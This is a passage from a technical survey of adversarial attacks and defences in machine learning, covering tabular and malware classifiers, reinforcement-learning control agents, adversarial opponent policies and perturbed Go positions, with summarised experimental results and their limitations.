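The pendulum results show how misleading a test can be when the attacker doesn't know the inputs are rounded. The attacker could move each input across six bins, so rounding could hardly have blocked the attack, yet the score under attack rose from 188 to 789. Almost all of this gain disappeared when the attacker took the rounding into account. Bins helped most in Walker2d, where the attacker could move each input by only half a bin. But very wide bins made Hopper perform badly even without an attack.

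Vector quantization lost less of its benefit than bins did when the attackers knew about the defense. Averaged over all tasks and conditions, including runs without an attack, its reported improvement over the undefended agent fell from 55% to 50%, while the improvement from bins fell from 31% to 20%. In Ant, even 500,000 stored lists are spread thinly over 111 dimensions, so a small change to the input seldom changes which list is the closest match. The agent also loses information it needs, and its score without an attack fell from 6,859 to 4,785. Training took about twice as long.

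These results are stronger evidence than those for rounded images, but they are still upper limits on robustness. Luu and colleagues consider the lack of a usable gradient one of the strengths of both defences, but a better attack might get around it.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, the same group (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tried a method that needs less computation. They rounded each input separately to one of 8 or 16 values learned from the data. On five control tasks, this raised a robustness score out of 100 by an average of 11 points, compared with about 6 for evenly spaced values.

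They also rounded the images in two Atari games to four learned values. In Freeway, an attack with a budget of 3/255 reduced the undefended agent's score from 33.9 to 0, while the defended agent still scored 32.9. In Pong, the defended agent lost almost every point at a budget of 10/255. The researchers did not compare attackers who knew about the rounding with those who did not, so some of these gains could disappear under an adaptive attack, as some did for the pendulum.

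## Tables, software and other records with rules

Researchers were studying how to get emails and files past classifiers years before Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs. *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi and colleagues, treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer is penalized for each change to a message. A year later, Lowd and Meek tested spam padded with words that are common in legitimate email. Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked messages past two kinds of filter, and 30 words were enough if the spammer could first send test messages. Both filters essentially add up a weight for each word, so many small contributions accumulate, as they do in a pixel attack on a linear classifier.

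Gradient attacks on malware detectors came slightly earlier than the image result. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), by Biggio and colleagues, included attacks on a detector of malicious PDF files and appeared about three months before the image paper by Szegedy and colleagues. In *CaFA* (2025), Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues credit both papers with popularising evasion attacks. Many recent attacks on records nevertheless borrow projected gradient descent (PGD) from work on images.

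### What the columns allow

Unlike pixels, the columns of a table differ in type and range, and an attacker often cannot change one without changing others. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort the rules that a changed record must obey into four kinds:

- Some columns cannot change. In a set of loans from the company Lending Club, the lender controls 19 columns, so an applicant cannot alter them.
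- Each column has a lowest and a highest possible value.
- Each column has a type. It may hold any number, only whole numbers or only categories. Models usually read a category as a group of zeros with a single 1, so a record that is 0.6 "renter" and 0.4 "owner" describes nobody.
- Some columns depend on others. An applicant cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total.

The size of a change is also harder to define. An L∞ limit of 0.05 makes little sense when one column is in dollars and another in months. Ben-Tov and colleagues divide each change by the range of its column. They also try to change as few columns as possible, using the number changed as a rough measure of the attacker's effort. But real costs can vary widely. Adding a character to a phishing page's address may cost nothing, while switching to a completely different address may require buying a new domain.

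"Imperceptible" has no obvious meaning for a row of numbers. Imperceptibility matters to some extent where staff review applications by hand, but Simonetto and colleagues report that nobody has tested the proposed measures of it against human judgement. They use the L2 norm because it is the most established. A small L2 change to a record may still alter the correct answer, and a record may look ordinary even after a large one.

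### A loan application

Suppose someone applies to borrow $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. The standard formula for equal monthly payments is:

payment = amount × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the monthly interest rate and n is the number of months. The payment comes to $332.14. Suppose also that a linear model computes a risk score of 0.01 × payment − 0.0003 × amount, and that the lender refuses any application scoring above 0.3. This application scores 0.321, so the lender refuses it.

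The gradient indicates that a lower payment and a higher amount would reduce the score. A small step in that direction reduces it to 0.241, but the new payment is too low for the new amount. Recomputing the payment from the formula makes the record valid again and raises the score above its starting value.

| Record | Amount | Payment | Score | Obeys the formula | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
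| Original | $10,000 | $332.14 | 0.321 | Yes | Refused |
| After a gradient step | $10,100 | $327.14 | 0.241 | No | Approved |
| After repair | $10,100 | $335.46 | 0.325 | Yes | Refused |
| Valid alternative | $9,300 | $308.89 | 0.299 | Yes | Approved |

The last row shows that a valid change can still succeed. With the term and interest rate fixed, the payment is always 3.32% of the amount, and when the two change together, the score falls only if the applicant borrows less. He has to borrow $700 less, whereas the gradient pointed toward a larger amount. It is debatable whether this is an adversarial example, because a smaller loan may really be safer.

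### Real objects and the numbers computed from them

The columns of a loan record come almost directly from a form, but the numbers that a malware detector takes as input correspond much less directly to the program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally separates the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs and documents, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a model takes as input. A function φ computes the features x of an object z, written φ(z) = x. For an Android app, each feature might record whether the app contains a particular permission or web address.

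An attacker who finds a change δ that would fool the detector still needs a working app with the features x + δ. In general, the attacker cannot compute one, because φ, which maps apps to features, has no inverse. Many apps can share the same features, and some lists of features belong to no possible app. For software, φ usually has no gradient either. Attacks through a camera are easier in this respect, because a simulation of the camera can supply a gradient for the printed pattern.

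The attacker therefore has to change the object itself, through a sequence of transformations T, and see which features result. Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a valid attack:

- Available transformations: the attacker must be able to make the changes. He may be able to add code to a program but not remove any safely.
- Preserved meaning: the object must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the researchers define this by a set of tests that both versions must pass.
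- Plausibility: the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the changes must survive other software, such as a tool that deletes unused code. JPEG compression is a similar obstacle for image attacks.

Meeting these conditions usually changes other features too. Adding one function to a program, for example, may require adding the code it depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call these changes side-effect features, written η, so the detector's input is x + δ + η instead of x + δ. In the loan example, η is the $8.32 that the repair adds to the payment. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can help or harm the attack, and for software the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

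The researchers prove that a real object can fool the model only if some permitted change in feature space also fools it. Proving that no such change exists would therefore rule out every real attack, but failing to find one would not. They also prove that a successful feature-space attack guarantees that a real attack exists if the attacker can produce every permitted change with valid transformations. This condition holds for the pixels of an image file, but not generally for programs.

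Pierazzi and colleagues also showed that the conditions do not make malware detectors safe. Using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded both DREBIN, a leading detector, and a hardened version of it. The hardened version spreads its weights more evenly over the features, so an attacker has to change more of them. Their system automatically produced thousands of altered apps, averaging a few minutes each. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detectors, so these are worst-case results.

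### Success with and without the rules

For most kinds of table, nobody has written down all the rules. CaFA, built by Ben-Tov and colleagues, learns them by searching the training records for patterns that almost always hold. It then runs TabPGD, a version of PGD that takes steps suited to each column and keeps whole numbers and categories valid. Finally, a logic solver changes as few further columns as it can to make the record obey the learned rules.

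The researchers tested CaFA on neural networks that detect phishing pages, predict which customers will buy a bank's product, and predict whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. The tables have only 10 to 13 columns. The results below are for a standard network. "Valid" means that the altered record obeys all the learned rules.

| Data | PGD, wrong answer | PGD, wrong and valid | TabPGD before repair, wrong answer | After repair, wrong answer | After repair, wrong and valid |
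|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 100% | 0.3% | 99.8% | 78.5% | 67.0% |
| Bank customers | 100% | 4.9% | 77.1% | 54.5% | 28.4% |
| Incomes | 100% | 3.5% | 86.6% | 72.6% | 32.5% |

Ordinary PGD always fooled the network but almost never produced a valid record. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers set PGD's limit so loosely that it could move values far outside their normal range. The repair step is a better test of the problem in the loan example. It lowered the share of TabPGD's records that fooled the network by 14 to 23 percentage points, but it raised the share that were valid and still fooled the network, which had been only 10% to 19% before the repair.

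These rates are approximate, partly because the researchers count any wrong answer as a success, even on records that the network misclassified before the attack (about 14% of the income records). The learned rules are also imperfect. For the bank data, 11.7% of real test records broke at least one of the 5,000 rules, while a quarter of the records that the researchers had deliberately made impossible broke none. Success rates under constraints also depend heavily on which constraints the researchers chose. With a much weaker set of rules, CaFA's success rate on the bank data was about 78% instead of about 30%.

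Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to turn CaFA's altered records into real web pages. They took 11 recent phishing pages that their network had detected and edited each by hand to match the new features. About 55% of the edited pages evaded the network and kept their appearance. The learned rules gave no advantage here over changing as few features as possible. The rules did not include some subtle dependencies, such as the fact that the shares of empty and external links on a page cannot add up to more than 100%.

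### Repairing the record at every step

Simonetto and colleagues write the rules by hand and use them throughout the attack. For each broken rule, their gradient method, CAPGD, subtracts a penalty from the loss. If a record must have no more open accounts than total accounts, the penalty is max(0, open − total), which is zero for a valid record. After each step, the method recomputes any column that a formula determines, such as the monthly payment.

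Repairing the record at every step changes the outcome in the loan example, because the next gradient starts from a valid record and can correct for what the repair undid. On the Lending Club data, it reduced accuracy under attack from 17.9% to 2.6% for a network called VIME and from 30.4% to 6.3% for another called TabNet. It made almost no difference on the phishing and hospital data.

The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first. If that fails, it runs MOEVA, a slower method that needs only the model's output probabilities. MOEVA keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects those that come closest to fooling the model while obeying the rules. The table shows the accuracy of five neural networks without CAA and under it, with an L2 limit of 0.5 on the changes. Altered records that break a rule count as failed attacks.

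| Data | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 93.6% → 8.9% | 94.4% → 10.8% | 92.5% → 49.5% | 93.3% → 58.0% | 93.4% → 11.0% |
| Loans | 69.5% → 7.9% | 68.3% → 0.0% | 67.0% → 2.4% | 66.4% → 53.6% | 67.4% → 0.4% |
| Botnet traffic | 95.3% → 95.3% | 97.8% → 94.0% | 95.1% → 40.8% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 96.1% → 0.0% |
| Hospital patients | 75.5% → 45.9% | 77.5% → 60.9% | 72.3% → 50.3% | 77.6% → 63.8% | 79.7% → 5.3% |

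The rules did not protect most networks from attack, but they could make a gradient method fail completely. The botnet data, which describe traffic from infected computers, have 756 columns and 360 rules. On these data, CAPGD, a gradient method, caused no additional errors in any of the five networks, but MOEVA fooled TabNet every time. With ten times as many rounds of search, MOEVA also reduced the accuracy of RLN and VIME to about zero. A network can therefore appear robust only because the search for valid records was too weak or too short.

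An attacker who doesn't know the rules does much worse. An earlier version of the work, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), tested attackers who had to design their changes on a substitute model. Those who knew the rules often succeeded on loans and phishing addresses, while those who didn't never succeeded. This assumes that the target system checks every rule and rejects invalid records, so a lender that never compares the payment with the loan amount would not have this protection.

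The two papers report different results for CPGD, the older gradient attack that CAPGD improves on. On the loan data, CPGD reduced RLN's accuracy to 1.9% in the 2023 paper but had no effect in the 2024 paper, possibly because the 2023 version of CPGD repaired the record at every step. The 2024 paper lists this repair as a feature that CPGD lacked.

### Training on impossible records

Adversarial training needs many attacked examples, and valid ones are slow to make. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, needed 45 seconds on average to make one working altered malware file, but 0.002 seconds to make an altered list of features with PGD. They tested whether training on quickly made, unrealistic examples protects a model against realistic attacks.

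For text, the unrealistic attack misspells words and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack is PGD and the realistic one, FENCE, is a gradient method that keeps related columns consistent. For Windows malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, alters the file itself and checks that it still runs. The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack.

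| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

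Unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnet traffic, some for text and almost none for malware. Using four times as many did not help with text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how the two kinds of attack move an example. For botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE pushed records in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. Both also changed the same column most, the number of bytes sent through one network port. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39, and the realistic attack moved files much further.

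One weakness of the malware comparison is that the researchers had to design the PGD examples on a separate neural network, because the detector was a random forest. But examples from MOEVA, which can attack a forest directly, did not help either, even when they obeyed the known rules for the features.

The perfect botnet scores may be too optimistic. FENCE relies on gradients, and adversarial training can hide them without making a model robust. Simonetto and colleagues found, on data from the same collection, that a gradient attack can fail where a search succeeds. FENCE also changes only features, so nobody sent the altered traffic over a network.

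Simonetto and colleagues concluded in 2023 that training on unrealistic examples is enough for tables, but their results vary. In the 2024 tests, this training raised RLN's accuracy on loans under the CAA attack from 0% to 63.0%, but raised VIME's only from 2.4% to 10.4%. Training failed altogether in two cases, after which TabNet recognised none of the bad loans and 0.2% of the botnet traffic, even without an attack.

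### Tree ensembles and the results of 2026

Many systems that read tables use decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above $50,000, and the results determine its output. A random forest combines the outputs of many trees. Boosted trees, such as those built by the program XGBoost, add up the outputs of trees that are each trained to correct the errors of the ones before.

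As with rounding, a tree's output changes only when a value crosses a threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow, but a small change to the input may still change the output. An income of $50,010 needs to change by only about $10 to get the other answer to the question above. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) cites earlier work that found random forests and boosted trees highly vulnerable when an attacker searched for the smallest change that fools every tree.

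Attackers can also use black-box methods, but these often don't enforce the rules. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's final predictions, with and without constraints. The unconstrained attack filled a category column with invalid values. Adding the constraints kept the column valid and added little to the running time, so enforcing the rules need not slow an attack much, at least when they are simple.

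*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests black-box attacks on tree ensembles used in cybersecurity and evaluates retraining on attacked examples as a defence. Its attacks change each column independently, which can produce impossible records and so overstate the danger. But it limits one attack's rounds to save computing time, which could understate the danger.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers XGBoost and tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model that is pretrained on many tables and reads labelled example records along with each new record. An attacker may therefore be able to tamper with the examples as well as the new records. For attacks on the new records, the study designs changes on a substitute model and compares their effect with that of random noise of the same size, a control that many studies of tables lack. However, it assumes an attacker can change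 every column, and it uses only two network traffic datasets, on which all the models are very accurate without an attack.

Work on finance has similar gaps. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) holds fixed the columns that a borrower cannot change and finds the same general pattern of robustness on data from two lenders. But its attacks leave out lenders' checks on applicants' claims and some of the dependencies between columns. *FraudBench* (2026) argues that tests for fraud detection should reflect how rare fraud is, the tree-based models that companies use and the limited power of real attackers. It also argues that these tests should count only attacks that produce valid records.

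## Control agents that read state vectors

A control agent, such as the program that moves a robot's legs, may read a new list of numbers many times a second. As in driving, each action affects the next input, so an error can shrink or grow.

Suppose a robot is x metres off its path, and one step later it is a·x metres off, where a depends on the robot and its controller. If a is 0.5, a single error of 10 cm shrinks to a tenth of a millimetre in ten steps. If a is 1.5, the same error grows to 5.8 m. Even when a is 0.5, an attacker who adds 10 cm at every step keeps the robot about 20 cm off its path. A learned agent may be stable in familiar situations but unstable elsewhere. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that small errors can compound once an agent leaves the situations it trained on.

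### Attacks on game frames

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the pixel attack to agents that play Atari games. They trained agents on four games with three learning algorithms and perturbed the frames with FGSM. Each agent read the last four frames in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers.

FGSM needs a correct label, which a game frame lacks. The researchers assumed that a trained agent plays well and used its top-ranked action as the label. The deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Like rounding, picking the highest leaves almost no gradient to follow, so the researchers applied a softmax to the estimates when designing the attack. They did not change the agent itself.

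An L∞ budget of 0.001 often cut an agent's score by at least half. This budget is about a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the frame as an ordinary image file would erase the perturbation. The attacker would have to change the numbers after the software converted the image, which takes deeper access than supplying a file. When the researchers limited the total change across all pixels instead, the attack changed a few pixels strongly, and in one Pong frame those changes formed a fake ball below the real one. The attacks also transferred to agents trained from a different random start and, less reliably, to agents trained with a different algorithm.

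Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, completely defeated a DQN agent in Breakout by perturbing just 1% of the frames, with access only to the agent's action probabilities.

Forcing an agent away from its preferred action at every step may even help it. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) describe a grid in which the routes to the goal and to a trap share a square where the agent must move right. An attack of this kind makes the agent less likely to reach the trap. They instead train a policy to earn as little reward as possible, then perturb the agent's observations so that it imitates that policy.

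### False readings of a true state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step has four parts:

1. The world is in state s.
2. The attacker replaces s with a false reading ν(s), chosen from a set B(s) of permitted readings.
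3. The agent chooses an action a using its policy π(a | ν(s)).
4. The world moves to a new state that depends on a and the true state s.

A car with a slightly wrong GPS reading can plan a route that would be safe from the reported position, then hit a wall near its actual position.

The researchers proved that every fixed agent has a worst possible attacker. But there may be no single best agent against such attackers, because protecting the agent in one state can reduce its reward in another. In a three-state example, the policy that is best without interference earns nothing under attack. An agent that acts at random still earns something because it ignores the false readings.

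They also proved a limit on the damage:

loss of expected reward ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

Here R is the largest reward or penalty in one step, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. D is the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that a permitted reading can cause. With a typical γ of 0.99, the limit is about 19,800 · R · D. Total discounted reward can vary by only 200 · R, so the limit is informative only if D is below about 1%. In practice, the limit is useful because it suggests a defence, penalising the agent during training if nearby readings lead to different actions.

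The experiments used simulated robots that earn reward by moving forward. The robots read quantities such as joint angles and speeds, which have different units, so the L∞ limit applies to rescaled values. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used training algorithm. The table shows average scores.

| Robot | Numbers read | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Strongest attack | Defended, no attack | Defended, strongest attack |
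|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The undefended agents lost 77% to 83% of their scores under attack. A short input gave no protection here, since the agent that read 11 numbers did almost as badly as the one that read 376. Random noise of the same size did little harm, so a test with ordinary sensor errors would have missed the weakness.

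Training on attacked observations worked much less well than it does for image classifiers. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) had reported preliminary gains from retraining a Pong agent on FGSM perturbations. But when Zhang and colleagues attacked the Humanoid agent during half of its training steps, it scored only 234 even without an attack. The penalty on changed actions worked better, and it also worked for Atari frames. Under an attack with a budget of 1/255, an undefended Pong agent lost every point, while one trained with the penalty still won every point.

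### Attackers that learn by trial and error

A year later, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained the attacker by reinforcement learning too. If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker's reward at each step is the negative of the victim's. This method needs no gradients from the victim, but the attacker has to run the victim many times.

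The learned attacker reduced the score of Ant, a four-legged robot, from 5,687 to −872, while the strongest earlier attack reduced it to 268. HalfCheetah's score fell from 7,117 to −660 under the learned attacker and to 489 under the strongest earlier attack. Earlier attacks had mostly stopped these robots, whereas the learned attacker made them move backwards.

The same paper shows that this vulnerability does not come only from neural networks. In a small grid world, the researchers computed the exact best action for every square and stored the results in a table. An attacker who could shift the agent's reported position by one square still led it into a trap repeatedly. Making a network respond more smoothly would not fix this, because the table contains no network error.

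Memory can help because an agent that remembers earlier readings and actions can account for a false position. In the grid world, a controller with eight internal memory states almost eliminated the effect of the attack. For the robots, the researchers gave the agent a network with memory and alternated between training it and training an attacker. With the 2020 penalty added, an Ant agent trained this way scored 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 under the worst of six attacks.

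Attacks have since improved. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a 2022 attack that learns which way to push the agent's actions. It lowered an ordinary Ant agent's score from 5,381 to −3,107, so the 2021 score of 3,765 might also be lower under this attack.

Li and colleagues also studied why robust agents often perform poorly when nobody attacks them. Training against the strongest attacker gives very low scores to promising but fragile policies, so it tends to settle on a safe, mediocre policy instead of passing through fragile ones to reach a better one. Their method, BARPO, uses a milder attacker that only tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible, and mixes in ordinary training. Each entry in the table gives the score without an attack, then the score under the worst of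 six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Trained against the strongest attacker | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 2,101 → 1,001 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 → 336 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 1,709 → 1,648 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

BARPO eliminated most of the drop in ordinary performance, but attacks still cut its agents' scores by a third to two-thirds. As with vector quantization, a better attack could lower the scores further.

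The theory is more encouraging than these scores. Li and colleagues build on a version of the model in which false readings never change the best action. Under that condition, there is an agent that is both optimal and robust. The condition resembles the requirement that an adversarial perturbation not change the correct answer. A fixed budget like those in the experiments may violate it in some states, for example when a robot is close to falling and a small difference in angle requires a different movement.

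### Who could change the readings

In these experiments, the attacker can overwrite every number at every step. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that real attackers usually cannot. For instance, a trader can place orders that appear in a rival program's market data but cannot alter other people's orders.

An attacker with access to a robot's internal signals could often command its motors directly and would not need to falsify sensor readings. An outsider might interfere with a single sensor, such as a GPS receiver, but would control only a few of the numbers in the state vector. Those numbers might also contradict the rest, as when a reported speed does not match the change in position. The robot experiments are therefore more useful as worst-case tests of sensor error than as forecasts of real attacks.

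Mohan and colleagues use models that predict a car's path through a junction from 97 numbers rather than images. Four numbers describe the car's own motion, three describe its position in the lane and the lane's curvature, and 80 describe the ten nearest road users. The last ten mark which of the road-user entries are real and which are empty. Mohan and colleagues assume that the attacker has already bypassed or compromised the car's perception software.

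The researchers ran three models on live data in an Audi Q8 at three junctions. Without an attack, the predicted end of the path was less than 0.1 m from the correct point. FGSM raised this error to 1.9–3.0 m, and PGD to 5.3–8.0 m. The false paths were often smooth enough for a car to follow, even when they left the lane. The predictions did not control the car, so the test could not show whether later readings would have corrected the errors.

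The budget makes these figures hard to interpret. It let the attack change every number by 0.05 in its own units, including the ten markers, which should be exactly 0 or 1. That is only 5 cm for a position in metres, but if lane curvature is in the usual units of 1/m, it turns a straight road into a bend with a 20 m radius. A model that then predicts a turn is responding correctly to a false description of the road. The paper also gives no results for random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from optimising the changes.

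### Opponents that attack through their own movements

In Gleave and colleagues' attack, the attacker controls an opponent in the same simulated world as the victim and can affect the victim's observations only by moving, so it doesn't need to falsify them. The victim reads the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The researchers call an opponent trained this way an adversarial policy.

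The victims were published agents that had learned games such as sumo wrestling and penalty shoot-outs by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps. The adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many. It could play against the victim without limit but could not see the victim's parameters. At the end of each game, it received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw.

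In "You Shall Not Pass", a humanoid runner tries to reach a line while a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. To check that the runner's observations caused the fall, the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical value. They also retrained a runner against both the normal and the adversarial blocker.

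| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Unable to see the blocker | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against both | 57% | about 10% |

When the blocker was hidden from the runner, the runner did worse against a normal opponent but almost never lost to the adversary. This is strong evidence that the adversary won through what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unusual behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner. The adversary also caused unusual activity inside the runner's network.

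Retraining protected the runner only against the adversary it had been retrained against. A new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first had against the original runner. It won by lying down and tripping the runner. This strategy was more physical than the first adversary's, which suggests that retraining had made the runner somewhat harder to confuse.

The attack was weaker in sumo, where a wrestler who falls loses immediately. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one humanoid victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other humanoid victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, lower rates than normal opponents achieved. Four-legged Ant wrestlers were much harder to beat this way.

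Gleave and colleagues link the difference to the number of values the adversary controls through its joints, 24 for a humanoid and 15 for an Ant. But the comparison covers only two body types, and a four-legged body may simply be harder to topple. Researchers have also trained adversarial policies for the board game Go, which doesn't involve balance.

### Changes to the game itself

An agent that reads a list of objects instead of pixels should be unaffected by changes in the objects' colour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on modified Atari games, including some with simpler rules, such as a road-crossing game in which the cars stand still. Colour changes did not affect the object-based agents, but they did much worse after most gameplay changes. The best of them, which use decision trees, lost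 less than 30% of their performance on nine of the 15 modified games. About 130 people played the same versions, and their scores rose on 13 of the 15.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested Pong agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. The computer opponent normally moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the paddle instead of the ball. They made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, which should make the game easier. An agent that read a list of object properties fell from a perfect 21 to −21. An ordinary pixel agent fell to about −4, and one that read pixels with the background removed still scored 20. The list left out irrelevant colours but still included the opponent's paddle position, which was misleading once the paddle stopped following the ball.

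The researchers chose these changes by hand rather than optimising them, so a deliberate search might find more harmful ones. The tests also relied on object-extraction software built for Atari games. An agent that gets its list of objects from a camera would instead depend on a detector, which an attacker might fool.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, searched for harmful changes. Their attacker may place up to three items, such as onions or dishes, in the kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked before play begins. This changes the kitchen itself, and the agent still observes it accurately. The table shows average scores in one of six layouts. RADIAL is a defence designed for small changes to observations, while BAT trains agents on kitchens with extra items.

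| Agent | Normal kitchen | Random items | Items chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400 | 36 | 5 |
| RADIAL | 288 | 48 | 51 |
| BAT | 460 | 279 | 196 |

Random items caused more than 90% of the ordinary agent's loss, so the agent was mostly vulnerable to unfamiliar kitchens in general. RADIAL helped only a little, even though an extra onion may look like a small change to a person. BAT helped much more and also raised the score in the normal kitchen.

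## Game positions and other discrete states

Go is a cleaner test than a camera or a simulated robot because the program receives the position exactly, so an attacker has no noise in which to hide a change. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white. Two players take turns placing stones. A connected group stays on the board while it touches an empty point, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last such point. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

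The best Go programs also outplay top professionals, so general weakness cannot explain a gross mistake. Most of the experiments attack KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself. Its network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then explores promising moves and likely replies, running the network on each new position. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, also called simulations. Search can correct a bad policy, but it makes few visits to moves that the policy gives a low probability, so it may never examine the right move.

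### Changes that leave the right move alone

Every change to a board position is visible, and many single-stone changes alter the best move. Symmetry is an exception, because when a Go board is rotated or reflected, the best move rotates or reflects with it. This gives eight equivalent versions of a board, and KataGo by default averages its policy over them.

Chess has fewer symmetries, because pawns move in only one direction and castling treats the two sides of the board differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares language models' judgements of chess positions with their judgements of the left-right mirror images. In 349 of its 500 pairs, the original position still allows castling but the mirror image cannot, so those pairs are only approximately equivalent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) avoids this problem when it rotates and reflects positions to test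 the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Its 200,000 artificial positions have no pawns or castling, so all seven rotations and reflections preserve the game.

Go allows many more safe changes, because late in a game a stone placed deep inside settled territory gains nothing. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from recorded games and added either one such "meaningless" stone or one of each colour, leaving the same player to move. They count a stone as meaningless if it affects the chance of winning about as little as a pass would.

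To check this automatically, they used an "examiner", which was KataGo with 800 simulations. Let V be the examiner's estimate that the player to move will win, v the attacked program's estimate, s the original position and s′ the altered one. An attack on the value succeeds under these conditions:

- The position keeps its meaning: |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1.
- The program was right before: |v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15.
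- The program is wrong afterwards: |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5.

If the examiner's estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.76 while the program's falls from 0.78 to 0.20, the attack succeeds. The examiner's estimate changes by only 0.04, while the gap between the two estimates grows from 0.02 to 0.56. An attack on the policy works similarly. The program must choose a good move before the change and, after it, a move that lowers the examiner's estimate by at least 0.5, even though the original move is still good.

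The examiner might make the same mistake as the program, particularly when both use KataGo's network. Lan and colleagues therefore had the examiner also evaluate the best move from the original position, and kept the higher of the two estimates.

An attacker has no gradient to follow on a board, so the method has to try stones one position at a time. The first and third conditions together require v(s′) to differ from V(s) by at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The method checks this first, without running the slow examiner on the altered position, and discards more than 99% of the candidates.

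### How often two stones are enough

Lan and colleagues attacked four Go programs on 99 games played by professionals and by other programs. When the four programs played without search, adding two stones led KataGo to choose a losing move in 92% of games and the other three to do so in 96% to 97%.

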